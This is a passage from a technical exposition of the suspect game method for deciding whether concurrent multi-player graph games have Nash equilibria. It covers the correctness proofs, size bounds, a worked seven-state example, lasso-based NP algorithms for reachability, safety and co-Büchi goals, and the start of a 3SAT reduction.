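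$$\text{every player in } \lambda(\eta)\cap L \text{ loses } \mathrm{proj}(\eta).$$

Two candidate plays with the same set $L$ of losers therefore give the same suspect game, which Bhaduri writes as $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G},L)$. There may be infinitely many candidates, but $n$ players have at most $2^n$ possible sets of losers, so there are at most $2^n$ different games to solve.

If $L$ is empty, Eve wins every play, as expected, since any profile whose outcome everyone wins is an equilibrium. Adding players to $L$ can only make the game harder for Eve, because she has to make more of the suspects lose. With finer preferences, Eve's winning condition also depends on how good the candidate is for each player.

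### The correctness theorem

Bouyer and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{G}$ has a Nash equilibrium from $s_0$ with outcome $\pi$ if and only if $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G},\pi)$ has a play $\rho$ from $(s_0,\mathrm{Agt})$ such that

- Adam obeys throughout $\rho$, and $\mathrm{proj}(\rho)=\pi$, and
- at every position of $\rho$, Eve has a strategy for the rest of the game that makes her win whatever Adam does, where the part of $\rho$ up to that position counts as the beginning of the play.

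The play $\rho$ contains more information than $\pi$ because it includes Eve's proposals. Different moves can lead to the same state but allow different deviations. On the channel with three devices, if all three players send, the next state is *clash* and no single player can prevent it. If only players 1 and 2 send, the next state is also *clash*, but either of them can let the other's message through by waiting. This is also why Eve needs a strategy at Adam's positions as well as her own. At an Adam position she has already proposed a move, and her strategy must cover every deviation from it.

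The proof relies on the fact that *strategies for Eve and profiles of $\mathcal{G}$ are essentially the same thing*. A profile assigns a move to every history of states. A strategy for Eve assigns a move to every history of the suspect game that ends at one of her positions. Once we fix Eve's strategy, the visited states determine the rest of such a history, because the strategy gives the proposed moves and the update rule gives the suspects. So we can read her strategy as a profile. In the other direction, Eve can follow a profile by looking only at the states. (Adam can also produce sequences of states that are impossible in $\mathcal{G}$, but then there are no suspects left, so it does not matter what Eve proposes.)

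When Eve follows a strategy profile $\sigma$, her strategy is winning from $(s_0,\mathrm{Agt})$ if and only if $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for $\pi$.

First suppose $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for $\pi$. Take any play $\eta$ in which Eve follows $\sigma$, and any player $A$ in $\lambda(\eta)$. Since $A$ was a suspect at every transition, the result on suspects of infinite paths gives $A$ a strategy $\sigma'$ with $\mathrm{Out}(s_0,\sigma[A\mapsto\sigma'])=\mathrm{proj}(\eta)$. Then $\mathrm{proj}(\eta)\lesssim_A\pi$, because $\sigma$ is a trigger profile. This holds for every player in $\lambda(\eta)$, so Eve wins $\eta$.

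Now suppose Eve's strategy is winning. Take any player $A$ and any strategy $\sigma'$ of hers, and let $\tau=\mathrm{Out}(s_0,\sigma[A\mapsto\sigma'])$. Adam can pick the states of $\tau$ in order. Player $A$ is a suspect at every transition, so she belongs to the final set of suspects. Since Eve wins this play, $\tau\lesssim_A\pi$. As $A$ and $\sigma'$ were arbitrary, $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for $\pi$.

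**From an equilibrium to $\rho$.** Let $\sigma$ be a Nash equilibrium with outcome $\pi$. Then $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for $\pi$, so Eve wins by following it. Let $\rho$ be the play in which she follows $\sigma$ and Adam always obeys. This play goes through the states of $\pi$. From any position of $\rho$, Eve can continue to follow $\sigma$. She then wins the whole play, because she has followed a winning strategy from the start.

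**From $\rho$ to an equilibrium.** Let $\rho$ be a play with the required properties. As long as Adam obeys, Eve proposes the same moves as in $\rho$. If he first disobeys at a position $(s,\mathrm{Agt},m)$, she switches to the strategy she has there by assumption.

This combined strategy is winning. If Adam disobeys at some point, Eve wins because she switches to a winning strategy. If he never disobeys, the play is $\rho$, whose states form $\pi$, and Eve wins because no player strictly prefers $\pi$ to itself.

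The combined strategy corresponds to a profile $\sigma$ of $\mathcal{G}$, which is a trigger profile for $\pi$ because Eve's strategy is winning. The outcome of $\sigma$ consists of the states visited when Adam always obeys, so it is $\pi$. Thus $\sigma$ is a trigger profile for its own outcome, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. ∎

The proof also shows how to construct the equilibrium. The players follow $\rho$, and after an unexpected state each plays her part of Eve's strategy against the remaining suspects. The deviator's part does not matter, since she is free to ignore it.

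### When can we forget the beginning of the play?

If the players' preference relations are prefix-independent, the second property in the theorem only requires $\rho$ to stay in Eve's winning region. This makes the property easier to check, because an algorithm can compute that region once and then look for $\rho$ inside it. A preference relation is prefix-independent if removing finite prefixes from two plays never changes how the player compares them. Büchi, co-Büchi, parity, Rabin, Streett and Muller objectives give prefix-independent preferences because they depend only on what happens infinitely often.

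If all preferences are prefix-independent, then so is Eve's winning condition, because the final set of suspects does not depend on how the play began. Eve can then still win from a position of $\rho$ exactly when that position is in her winning region, regardless of the earlier moves. Therefore, for single objectives of these kinds, $\mathcal{G}$ has an equilibrium with losing set $L$ if and only if $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{G},L)$ has a play from $(s_0,\mathrm{Agt})$ that stays in Eve's winning region, along which Adam obeys and exactly the players in $L$ lose.

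For safety objectives, this test can reject an equilibrium. Consider a one-player game with two states, $b$ and $c$, whose only edges go from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ to itself. The player starts at $b$, and her objective is to avoid $b$, so she loses the only play, $b,c,c,c,\dots$. She has no choices, so the only strategy profile is an equilibrium.

But the position $(c,\{1\})$ is not in Eve's winning region. A play that starts at $c$ never visits $b$, so the player, who is in $L$, would win and Eve would lose. On $\rho$, however, the play has already visited $b$, so the player has lost and Eve wins whatever happens next. For safety objectives, an algorithm must therefore track who has already lost. The test still never accepts a wrong outcome, because if $\rho$ stays in the winning region, Eve can make the remaining suspects in $L$ lose without relying on what happened earlier in the play.

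Reachability objectives also depend on the beginning of a play, but the test works for them because the players in $L$ never reach their targets on $\pi$, so none of them has already won at any point along $\pi$. Bhaduri's algorithm for reachability objectives uses the test in this form.

### Why the suspect game is not too large

The number of positions in the suspect game is not exponential in the size of the input, even though a set of $n$ players has $2^n$ subsets. If only a few players have a choice at each state, most subsets can never occur as sets of suspects. If many players have a choice, the transition table, which is part of the input, is already very long.

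Suppose Adam disobeys at a state $s$ and $k$ suspects remain. Each suspect could have caused the new state, but only with an action other than the proposed one, so each has at least two actions at $s$. These actions combine into at least $2^k$ moves at $s$, and the table has an entry for each move.

To count the positions reachable from the positions $(s,\mathrm{Agt})$, we write $|\mathrm{States}|$ for the number of states and $|\mathrm{Tab}|$ for the length of the table in bits. If there are at least two states, $|\mathrm{Tab}|$ is at least the number of table entries.

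- As long as Adam obeys, the positions have the form $(s,\mathrm{Agt})$ or $(s,\mathrm{Agt},m)$. There are at most $|\mathrm{States}|+|\mathrm{Tab}|$ of these.
- Suppose Adam first disobeys at $s$. From then on, all suspects belong to the set $D_s$ of players with at least two actions at $s$. This set has $2^{|D_s|}$ subsets, which is at most the number of table entries for $s$. If we add this up over all states $s$, at most $|\mathrm{Tab}|$ sets of suspects can occur after a disobedience. Each of them can appear in at most $|\mathrm{States}|$ positions of Eve and $|\mathrm{Tab}|$ positions of Adam.

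Altogether there are at most $(|\mathrm{States}|+|\mathrm{Tab}|)\cdot(1+|\mathrm{Tab}|)$ reachable positions. Bouyer and colleagues count less tightly and give the bound

$$(|\mathrm{States}|+|\mathrm{Tab}|)\cdot\big(1+(|\mathrm{States}|+|\mathrm{Tab}|)\cdot|\mathrm{Tab}|\big),$$

which is also polynomial in the size of the input.

For the channel with two devices, $|\mathrm{States}|=4$ and $|\mathrm{Tab}|=32$, so the published bound is 41,508, but the game actually has 80 positions. All four subsets of the two players can occur at each of the four states, so Eve has 16 positions. She has four possible proposals at each, so Adam has 64. In a game with 100 players where only three players have a choice at each state, between two actions each, a single state contributes at most 8 sets of suspects, although the 100 players have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

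The argument depends on the transition table being given explicitly. If short formulas described the transitions instead, the number of suspect sets could be exponential in the length of the input. Even with an explicit table, a small suspect game is not always easy to solve, because Eve may have to make several suspects lose at once, and there may be exponentially many losing sets to try.

### From timed games to the suspect game

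The construction grew out of research on timed games, in which all players simultaneously choose an action and how long to wait before taking it. The player with the shortest delay determines what happens next. One cannot turn such a game into a turn-based one by assigning each state to a player, because nobody knows in advance who will choose the shortest delay.

Bouyer, Brenguier and Markey computed equilibria by turning a timed game into a finite concurrent game in *Nash Equilibria for Reachability Objectives in Multi-player Timed Games* (2010). They combined this with a general characterisation of Nash equilibria that also covers infinite concurrent games. The definition of suspects in the 2015 article comes from the 2010 paper. In the same month, they published a separate method for two players in *Computing Equilibria in Two-Player Timed Games via Turn-Based Finite Games*.

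Ummels then joined them for *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Büchi Objectives* (2011), which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists when every player has a Büchi objective. The same four wrote *Concurrent Games with Ordered Objectives* (2012), which deals with players who have several goals. Brenguier's thesis, *Nash equilibria in concurrent games*, covers the link between equilibria and winning strategies and applies it to timed games. The 2015 article by Bouyer and colleagues is an extended version of the group's conference papers, and its algorithms are all based on the suspect game.

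Later work changed what the positions record. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) deals with deviations by coalitions. In its "deviator game", Eve and Adam each choose a complete move, and the position contains the set of players whose actions have differed between the two moves so far. This set grows during the play, whereas a set of suspects shrinks. In *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017), the players see only a common signal and may not know the current state, so Eve's position lists, for each possible deviator, the states the game could be in.

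### Why nothing may be random

The definition of a suspect only makes sense if the proposed move leads to exactly one state, so that any other state means that somebody deviated. Suppose that in matching pennies player 2 shows heads and player 1 is supposed to toss her coin. Both *same* and *different* are then possible without a deviation, and if the next state is *same*, the others cannot tell whether player 1 tossed the coin or chose heads. Random transitions cause the same difficulty, because an unexpected state may be due to chance. The correctness proof also relies on a profile having a single outcome. With randomness, the players would have to compare probabilities of winning instead of individual plays.

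No construction can avoid this restriction for all games with randomness. As Bouyer and colleagues recall, Ummels and Wojtczak proved that no algorithm can decide whether a game with random transitions has a Nash equilibrium, even for reachability or Büchi objectives and whether or not the players may randomise. They proved a similar result for randomised strategies in games with deterministic transitions. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) report in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the constrained problem for expected payoffs is undecidable even for ten-player games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do.

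## What does the suspect game show on a small example?

The game below is the earlier four-player game without an equilibrium, with new names. It has only seven states, so we can work through its suspect game by hand. A and B choose at the same time, and C may then have to punish one of them without having seen their actions.

| State | Who chooses | Next state | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
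| *start* | C and D each pick 0 or 1 | *out* if equal, *meet* if different | 4 |
| *meet* | A and B each pick 0 or 1 | *good* after (0,0), otherwise *fork* | 4 |
| *fork* | C picks left or right | *left* or *right* | 2 |
| *out*, *good*, *left*, *right* | nobody | the same state again | 4 |

The transition table has 14 entries. Each needs three bits to name one of seven states, so the table takes 42 bits. All four players have reachability objectives: A wants to reach *right*, B wants *left*, C wants *out* or *good*, and D wants *meet*. D therefore wins as soon as the play gets past the first round.

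Only five choices matter in a pure profile: those of C and D at *start*, those of A and B at *meet*, and C's plan for *fork*. These give 32 profiles, which we could check individually. The suspect game groups them by outcome, and there are only four outcomes.

### Which sets of suspects occur

Play begins at the position (*start*, ABCD), where ABCD stands for the set of all four players. These are the non-empty sets of suspects that can occur at each state:

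| State | Possible sets of suspects |
|---|---|
| *start* | ABCD |
| *out* | ABCD, CD |
| *meet* | ABCD, CD |
| *good* | ABCD, CD, A, B |
| *fork* | ABCD, CD, AB |
| *left* | ABCD, CD, AB, C |
| *right* | ABCD, CD, AB, C |

The set CD arises when Adam disobeys at *start*, because either C or D could have changed whether their choices matched, while A and B had no choice there. The set AB arises when Eve proposes (0,0) at *meet* and Adam goes to *fork*, because either A or B could have caused this by picking 1.

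If Eve proposes (1,0) at *meet* and Adam goes to *good*, only A could have caused this move. If she proposes (0,1), only B could have, and if she proposes (1,1), no single player could have. At *fork*, only C can cause an unexpected step.

The empty set can also occur at every state, since Adam may pick any state. This gives Eve 27 positions, out of the 112 pairs of a state and a set of players. Adam has 46, one for each proposal Eve can make at each of her positions. The total is 73, while Bouyer and colleagues' general bound is 100,891 for this game.

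### The four candidates

For each candidate outcome, the next table gives a disobedience with which Adam wins.

| Candidate, after *start* | Winners | Losing set $L$ | Adam's winning reply | Suspects | Suspects in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *out* | C | A, B, D | *meet* instead of *out* | C, D | D |
| *meet*, *good* | C, D | A, B | *fork* instead of *good* | A, B | A, B |
| *meet*, *fork*, *left* | B, D | A, C | *out* instead of *meet* | C, D | C |
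| *meet*, *fork*, *right* | A, D | B, C | *out* instead of *meet* | C, D | C |

If the candidate ends in *out*, Eve has to propose equal choices at *start*. Adam goes to *meet*, which is D's target, so D has won. Adam then obeys Eve for the rest of the play to keep D among the suspects. C is also a suspect, but she wins in the candidate, so Eve does not need to make her lose. In the original game, Adam's move to *meet* corresponds to D switching her choice.

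**If the candidate play ends in *left* or *right***, Eve has to propose different choices at *start*, and Adam goes to *out*. C is then a suspect. She loses in the candidate play, but *out* is one of her targets. Eve cannot respond because the play never leaves *out*.

To win here, Adam has to disobey in the first round. If the candidate ends in *left* and he waits until *fork* before going to *right*, C is the only suspect, and she loses at *right* too. Going from *meet* to *good* doesn't help him either, because at most one of A and B is a suspect and neither wins at *good*. C would win there, but she is not a suspect, because she has no choice at *meet*.

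**Ending in *good*.** This is the only candidate where Eve gets to choose a punishment. She has proposed (0,0) at *meet*, and Adam has gone to *fork*. The position is now (*fork*, AB), and both suspects are in $L$. Eve has two possible proposals:

- If she proposes that C go left, Adam obeys. The position becomes (*left*, AB), where B has reached her target.
- If she proposes that C go right, Adam obeys again. The position becomes (*right*, AB), where A has reached hers.

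Adam should not disobey a second time. If Eve proposes left and he goes right, only C could have caused that step. C is not in the suspect set AB, so no suspects remain and Eve wins.

In the original game, this means that no plan C can have for *fork* deters both A and B.

All four candidates fail, so the game has no equilibrium. Checking all 32 profiles confirms this. In 16 of them the play ends in *out*, and D gains by switching. In 4 it ends in *good*, and A or B gains by switching. In the remaining 12 it ends in *left* or *right*, six each, and C gains by switching at *start*.

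### Eve can win from the start without an equilibrium

For the candidate that ends in *good*, Eve has a winning strategy from (*start*, ABCD). She proposes equal choices. If Adam obeys, the play stays at *out*, where A and B both lose. If he goes to *meet*, the suspects are C and D, neither of whom is in $L$, so Eve wins however the play continues.

This does not contradict the correctness theorem, because the strategy leads to *out* when Adam obeys, whereas the candidate ends in *good*. The corresponding profile is a trigger profile for *good*, but D loses in the profile's actual outcome and can do better by deviating.

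To produce the candidate, Eve must propose different choices, and Adam can then obey, which takes the play to (*meet*, ABCD). Eve has no winning strategy there. If she proposes (0,0), Adam goes to *fork* as before. If she proposes anything else, he obeys and reaches (*fork*, ABCD), where A and B are still suspects and one of them will win. This is why the theorem's condition covers every position on the path, not just the first.

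For the other three candidates, Eve cannot win from the first position. Whatever she proposes, Adam can take the play to *meet* with D still a suspect when $L$ = {A, B, D}, and to *out* with C still a suspect when $L$ = {A, C} or {B, C}.

### Letting C see the actions

Suppose C can see which actions A and B chose at *meet*. The following profile is then an equilibrium:

- At *start*, C picks 0 and D picks 1.
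- At *meet*, A and B both pick 0.
- At *fork*, C goes left if A picked 1, and right otherwise.

The play ends in *good*, where C and D win. If A deviates by picking 1, C goes left and A still loses. If B deviates, C goes right and B still loses. C does no worse by carrying out the threat, because she loses at both *left* and *right*.

In the suspect game, the position (*fork*, AB) splits into two, one where only A is a suspect and one where only B is, and Eve can make a different proposal at each. The other three outcomes fail for the same reasons as before, so every equilibrium of this version ends in *good*.

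C's plan uses only A's action. If the play reaches *fork* even though A picked 0, B must have deviated. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) uses the same inference in a game with three possible deviators and two players who punish them. If the punishers can observe two of the three, they can identify the third by elimination. If they can observe only one, they can't tell the other two apart, and the equilibrium disappears.

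We can get the same effect without showing C any actions by splitting *fork* into two states. Let (1,0) and (1,1) lead to *forkA*, and let (0,1) lead to *forkB*. C has the same two options at both, with the same results. C can now tell from the visited states who deviated from (0,0), so C can go left from *forkA* and right from *forkB*, and *good* is again an equilibrium outcome. The transition table grows from 14 to 16 entries.

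Software that analyses such systems often merges states from which exactly the same things can happen, but merging *forkA* and *forkB* would destroy the equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018) use a pair of three-player games to prove that one game can have an equilibrium while a bisimilar game has none. Games are bisimilar if each can match the other step by step. The two games satisfy the same formulas of the usual temporal logics, yet only the one with separate states has an equilibrium. Their example does not need a fourth player or an extra first round, because after the deviation the punisher plays matching pennies against whichever of the other two players she chooses.

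### Punishing both suspects

C does not always need to know who deviated. Suppose she has a third action at *fork*, which leads to a new state *stop* that the play never leaves and that is nobody's target. Eve proposes this action at (*fork*, AB). If Adam obeys, A and B both lose. If he disobeys, no suspects remain. So Eve wins, and *good* is an equilibrium outcome even though C sees only the states.

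The punishment can also come from the suspects themselves. Suppose C again has only two actions at *fork*, but A and B can now each stop the game there, which sends the play to *stop*. If neither does, the play goes where C chooses. Eve proposes that both stop the game. Adam can then reach *left* or *right* only if both A and B change their actions, which would leave no suspects.

This works for the players because A and B know more than C does. If A has followed her strategy and the play still reaches *fork*, she knows that B deviated, so she stops the game, even if B would prefer to let it continue. B reasons the same way about A.

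An example in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* also relies on this. One player cannot tell which of two others deviated, so she has to choose the same action in both cases. The innocent one of the two knows who deviated and helps punish the deviator.

### Without the first round

Now let the original game begin at *meet*, with C again seeing only the states. D has already won and has no choices, so we can leave her out. A, B and C have one binary choice each, which gives eight profiles:

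| Choices of A and B | C plans to go left | C plans to go right |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | *good*, but B gains by picking 1 | *good*, but A gains by picking 1 |
| (0,1), (1,0) or (1,1) | *left*, equilibrium | *right*, equilibrium |

Six of the eight profiles are equilibria. In one of them, A picks 1, B picks 0 and C goes left, and B wins. A could move the play to *good* by picking 0, but she loses there too. C would not gain by going right. In the full game, the only thing that rules out this outcome is that C can escape it by switching at *start*.

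C loses in all six equilibria of this shorter game. The answer to the existence problem is therefore yes, but the answer to the constrained problem, "is there an equilibrium in which C wins?", is no. Adding the first round reduces the constrained problem to the existence problem, because it gives C or D a profitable deviation from every equilibrium in which C loses.

If C could see the actions of A and B, there would also be an equilibrium in which she wins, because the threats described above also work from *meet*.

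## How is existence decided for reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals?

By the correctness theorem, a game has an equilibrium exactly when the suspect game for some candidate outcome contains a suitable play. There are infinitely many candidates, and most never settle into a repeating pattern, but an algorithm only has to consider short lassos. Bouyer and colleagues' algorithm therefore guesses a lasso and checks whether any player could gain by leaving it. This check takes polynomial time for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives, although the obvious method for safety objectives takes exponential time.

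### Why short lassos are enough

For a play $\rho$, let $\mathrm{Occ}(\rho)$ be the set of states it visits and $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$ the set of states it visits infinitely often. Consider a game with $n$ states in which every player is indifferent between plays that agree on both sets. All eight standard objectives have this property. The lasso theorem of Bouyer and colleagues says that if $\rho$ is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, then some Nash equilibrium has an outcome of the form

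$$\rho'=\pi\,\tau^\omega,\qquad \mathrm{Occ}(\rho')=\mathrm{Occ}(\rho),\quad \mathrm{Inf}(\rho')=\mathrm{Inf}(\rho),\quad |\pi|,|\tau|\le n^2.$$

Here $\tau^\omega$ means that the path $\tau$ repeats forever, and $|\pi|$ is the number of states on $\pi$. Every player gets the same result from $\rho'$ as from $\rho$.

To build the lasso, we keep some steps of $\rho=s_0s_1s_2\dots$ and cut out the rest. We mark every position where $\rho$ visits a state for the first time. We also mark a position $N$ by which $\rho$ has visited all its states and after which it visits only states in $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$. Between consecutive marks, we remove cycles by repeatedly skipping ahead to the current state's last appearance before the next mark and taking the step that $\rho$ takes there. This gives a path from $s_0$ to $s_N$, and the states before $s_N$ form $\pi$.

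We construct the loop $\tau$ in the same way, continuing from $N$. The marks are now the first visits after $N$ to each of the other states in $\mathrm{Inf}(\rho)$, and then the first return to $s_N$ after those visits. The states from $s_N$ up to but not including this return form $\tau$.

Before reaching the $(i+1)$th new state, $\rho$ has visited only $i$ distinct states, so without cycles this stretch takes at most $i$ steps. The last stretch, which leads to $s_N$ or back to it, takes at most $n$. So $\pi$ and $\tau$ each have at most $1+2+\dots+(n-1)+n=n(n+1)/2$ states, which is at most $n^2$.

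A play on the two-device channel might start in *quiet* and then alternate between runs of *sent1* and single visits to *sent2*. If each run is one slot longer than the last, the play never becomes periodic. The construction turns this play into *quiet*, *sent1*, followed by the loop *sent2*, *sent1*.

**Copying the reactions to deviations.** Let $\sigma$ be the old equilibrium. We need a new profile $\sigma'$ that produces $\rho'$ and deters every player from leaving it. Write $\rho'=r_0r_1r_2\dots$, and let $c(j)$ be the position in $\rho$ from which we copied the step from $r_j$ to $r_{j+1}$. Every lap of the loop uses the same positions.

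- As long as the play follows $\rho'$, the new profile prescribes after $r_0\dots r_j$ the move that $\sigma$ prescribes after $s_0\dots s_{c(j)}$. This move leads to $r_{j+1}$.
- If the play leaves $\rho'$ after $r_j$ and continues with the states $h$, the new profile prescribes the move that $\sigma$ prescribes after $s_0\dots s_{c(j)}h$.

So the players respond to a deviation after $r_j$ as they would have responded to the same deviation at position $c(j)$ of the old play.

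To see why nobody gains, suppose player $B$ changes her strategy. If the play still follows $\rho'$, her result stays the same. Otherwise the play has the form $r_0\dots r_j\,d$, where $d$ is the part after it leaves $\rho'$. Against the old profile, $B$ could have followed $\rho$ up to position $c(j)$ and then deviated in the same way, producing $s_0\dots s_{c(j)}\,d$.

These two plays visit the same states infinitely often, because both end with $d$. They also visit the same states overall. On $\pi$, the construction keeps the first visits in their original order, so $r_0\dots r_j$ contains exactly the states that $\rho$ has seen by position $c(j)$. On $\tau$, both beginnings contain all the states of $\rho$. So $B$ is indifferent between the two deviations, and she is also indifferent between $\rho$ and $\rho'$. If the new deviation were an improvement, the old one would have been an improvement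 too, which is impossible because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium. ∎

The loop must not start too early. Suppose a play alternates between $x$ and $y$, starting at $x$. At $x$, player 1 can try to leave for a state $d$, where the play then stays, but player 2 blocks the exit at every visit except the first. Player 1 wants to visit $y$ and end up at $d$, and player 2 doesn't care what happens. This is an equilibrium, because player 1 can leave only at the first visit and would then miss $y$. If the loop copied the first visit to $x$, the exit would be open on every repetition, and player 1 could leave after visiting $y$. The proof by Bouyer and colleagues starts copying the loop as soon as only recurring states remain, which here is immediately. That is harmless for the eight standard objectives, but the general theorem needs the loop to start later.

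The theorem also fails when objectives can compare numbers of visits. Bouyer and colleagues consider objectives such as visiting two sets of states equally often, and only finitely often. With such objectives, the play can simulate a program with two counters, so no algorithm solves the value problem or either of the equilibrium problems.

### Guess, then check

Since the new profile copies the same positions in every lap, its moves repeat along with the states. An algorithm can therefore guess the moves as well:

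1. Guess the paths $\pi$ and $\tau$, with at most $n^2$ states each, and for every step a move that leads to the next state.
2. Read off who wins the play $\pi\tau^\omega$. Reject the guess if this violates the bounds in the constrained problem. The losers form the set $L$.
3. Consider every step on the lasso, with state $s$ and move $m$, and every state $t$ to which $m$ does not lead. Let $P$ be the set of suspects for the transition from $s$ to $t$. Check that Eve can win from $(t,P)$, given the path so far.

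The algorithm answers "yes" if some guess passes all the checks. The lasso and its moves then form the short proof that membership in NP requires. There are at most $2n^2$ steps with fewer than $n$ deviations each, and a deviation passes at once if none of its suspects is in $L$. The algorithm need not try every possible losing set, because each lasso determines its own. Bhaduri uses the same procedure to look for an equilibrium with at least a given number of winners, changing only the second step.

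For reachability and co-Büchi objectives, the algorithm can ignore the path so far in the third step, so it computes Eve's winning region once for the given $L$ and checks that the whole lasso stays inside it.

The remaining problem is a two-player game, and its difficulty depends on the condition that makes a player lose. In the table, $T_A$ is the set $T$ from player $A$'s objective.

| Players' objectives | What must happen to a remaining suspect $A$ in $L$ | Eve's goal | Copies of the suspect game needed |
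|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | the play never visits $T_A$ | one safety condition | 1 |
| Safety | the play visits $T_A$ | several reachability conditions at once | up to $2^k$, for $k$ suspects who have not yet lost |
| Co-Büchi | the play visits $T_A$ infinitely often | several Büchi conditions at once | $\lvert L\rvert+1$ |

### Reachability goals

Eve can make the remaining suspects in $L$ lose by avoiding all positions in the set

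$$B_L=\{(s,P)\mid s\in T_A\text{ for some }A\in P\cap L\}.$$

A play that passes through $B_L$ can still be good for Eve if $A$ later drops off the list of suspects. But Adam can prevent this by obeying from then on, which keeps $A$ on the list after she reaches her target. Eve therefore wins from exactly those positions from which she can avoid $B_L$. The algorithm finds them by computing Adam's attractor of $B_L$ and taking every position outside it.

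In the earlier seven-state game, $L$ consists of A and B for the candidate that ends in *good*. The set $B_L$ contains (*left*, AB) and (*right*, AB), among others. The positions (*fork*, AB) and (*fork*, ABCD) join the attractor because Adam can obey whichever proposal Eve makes. Every proposal at (*meet*, ABCD) lets Adam move to one of these two positions, so (*meet*, ABCD) also joins. The lasso passes through (*meet*, ABCD), so the algorithm rejects the candidate.

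### Safety goals

With safety objectives, Eve needs something to happen to every player in $L$. The play must either visit the set that the player wants to avoid or show that she is not the deviator. For each $A$ in $L$, let

$$T'_A=\{(s,P)\mid s\in T_A\text{ or }A\notin P\}.$$

Eve wins exactly the plays that visit $T'_A$ at least once for every $A\in L$. The visits can come in any order, and the best order can depend on what Adam does.

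The standard way to solve such a game is to add to each position the set of players in $L$ whose $T'_A$ the play has already visited. Eve then only has to reach a position where this set is all of $L$, and an attractor computation can decide whether she can. But there are $2^{|L|}$ possible sets, and $L$ can contain almost all the players.

We cannot expect a much better method for the general problem. *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow and Horn, 2010) proves that deciding who wins a game with several reachability conditions is PSPACE-complete. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) shows that this remains true when each target set has only three elements. If Eve makes all the choices, the problem is still NP-complete.

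The easier version already arises in the suspect game. Suppose a single player, not in $L$, makes all the choices. If Adam disobeys, none of the remaining suspects is in $L$, so he loses. So Eve wins from the start if and only if some path visits the set of every player in $L$. Computing her whole winning region would require solving this NP-complete problem.

The refined algorithm of Bouyer and colleagues avoids computing that region by checking only the positions after a first deviation. This is enough because the guessed lasso already shows that everyone in $L$ loses if Adam always obeys. Suppose Adam deviates from the lasso at state $s$ and the play reaches $(t,P)$. Let $K$ be the set of players in $P\cap L$ who have not yet lost on the path so far. Eve only has to make each player in $K$ lose or clear them of suspicion, so the algorithm only needs to remember subsets of $K$.

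There are few of these subsets because $2^{|P|}$ is at most the number of table entries for $s$, which is also why the suspect game is small. The enlarged game therefore has polynomial size, and the attractor computation on it takes polynomial time. This fits a general result of Bose and colleagues that these games can be solved in polynomial time if the number of target sets with more than one element is at most logarithmic in the size of the game.

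In the earlier example with 100 players, only three players have a choice at each state. Checking each deviation separately needs at most eight copies of the suspect game, while the naive method may need about $10^{30}$ copies.

Leaving out the players who have already lost is important. On the channel with three devices, suppose player 1 always wins, while players 2 and 3 have the safety objective that player 1 never gets through. In the candidate play, player 1 always sends and the others wait. After the first slot, players 2 and 3 have both lost, so $K$ is empty and all later deviations pass the check. But in the first slot, Adam can answer with a clash. Players 2 and 3 are then both suspects, and neither has lost. If Eve keeps asking player 1 to send alone, Adam keeps answering with clashes, and no other proposal helps her. The candidate fails because player 2 could have jammed the channel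 from the beginning.

The algorithm only has to check $\pi$ and one lap of $\tau$, because in later laps the possible deviations are the same and at least as many players have already lost.

### Co-Büchi goals

With the same sets $T'_A$, Eve now wins exactly the plays that visit $T'_A$ infinitely often for every $A\in L$. Once $A$ drops off the list of suspects, the condition for $A$ holds automatically, because $A$ never returns to the list.

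Although Eve has to do more than visit each set once, the problem becomes easier, because she can deal with the sets in a fixed order. Number the players in $L$ from 1 to $k$ and add a counter to each position, starting at 0:

- At a value $i<k$, the counter waits for the set of player $i+1$. It goes up by one when the play visits that set, and otherwise stays the same.
- At $k$, it returns to 0 in the next step.

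Eve's goal is now the single Büchi condition that the counter reaches $k$ infinitely often. The algorithm can ignore a visit to a set while the counter is on a different one, because the play has to visit that set again anyway. With reachability conditions, the play may never return to a set it visited out of turn, so a counter is not enough and the algorithm has to record the subset of sets already visited.

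The counter has $k+1$ values, so the enlarged game has polynomial size even if $L$ contains every player. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) gives an algorithm that solves games with $k$ Büchi conditions and $v$ positions in time $O(k\cdot v^2)$. The algorithm for equilibria can therefore compute Eve's full winning region in polynomial time.

### Turning a formula into a game

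The constrained existence problem is therefore in NP for all three kinds of objective. To prove that it is also NP-hard, we can translate the problem 3SAT into it. An instance of 3SAT is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of truth values makes all the clauses true. Let $\varphi$ consist of these two clauses:

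$$x_1\lor x_2\lor\neg x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2\lor\neg x_3.$$

The game has a player $A$, who makes all the choices, and players $C_1$ and $C_2$, one for each clause. It starts at $q_1$:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| $q_1$ | $x_1$ or $\neg x_1$, as $A$ chooses |
| $x_1$, $\neg x_1$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | $x_2$ or $\neg x_2$, as $A$ chooses |
| $x_2$, $\neg x_2$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | $x_3$ or $\neg x_3$, as $A$ chooses |
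| $x_3$, $\neg x_3$ | *end* |
| *end* | *end* |

For reachability goals, each clause player's target is the set of literals in her clause, so $C_1$ has the target $\{x_1,x_2,\neg x_3\}$ and $C_2$ has $\{\neg x_1,\neg x_2,\neg x_3\}$. As in Bhaduri's version of the reduction, every state is a target of $A$, so she always wins. The clause players cannot affect the play, so every profile is an equilibrium. It remains to decide whether some profile satisfies the constraint that $C_1$ and $C_2$ both win.

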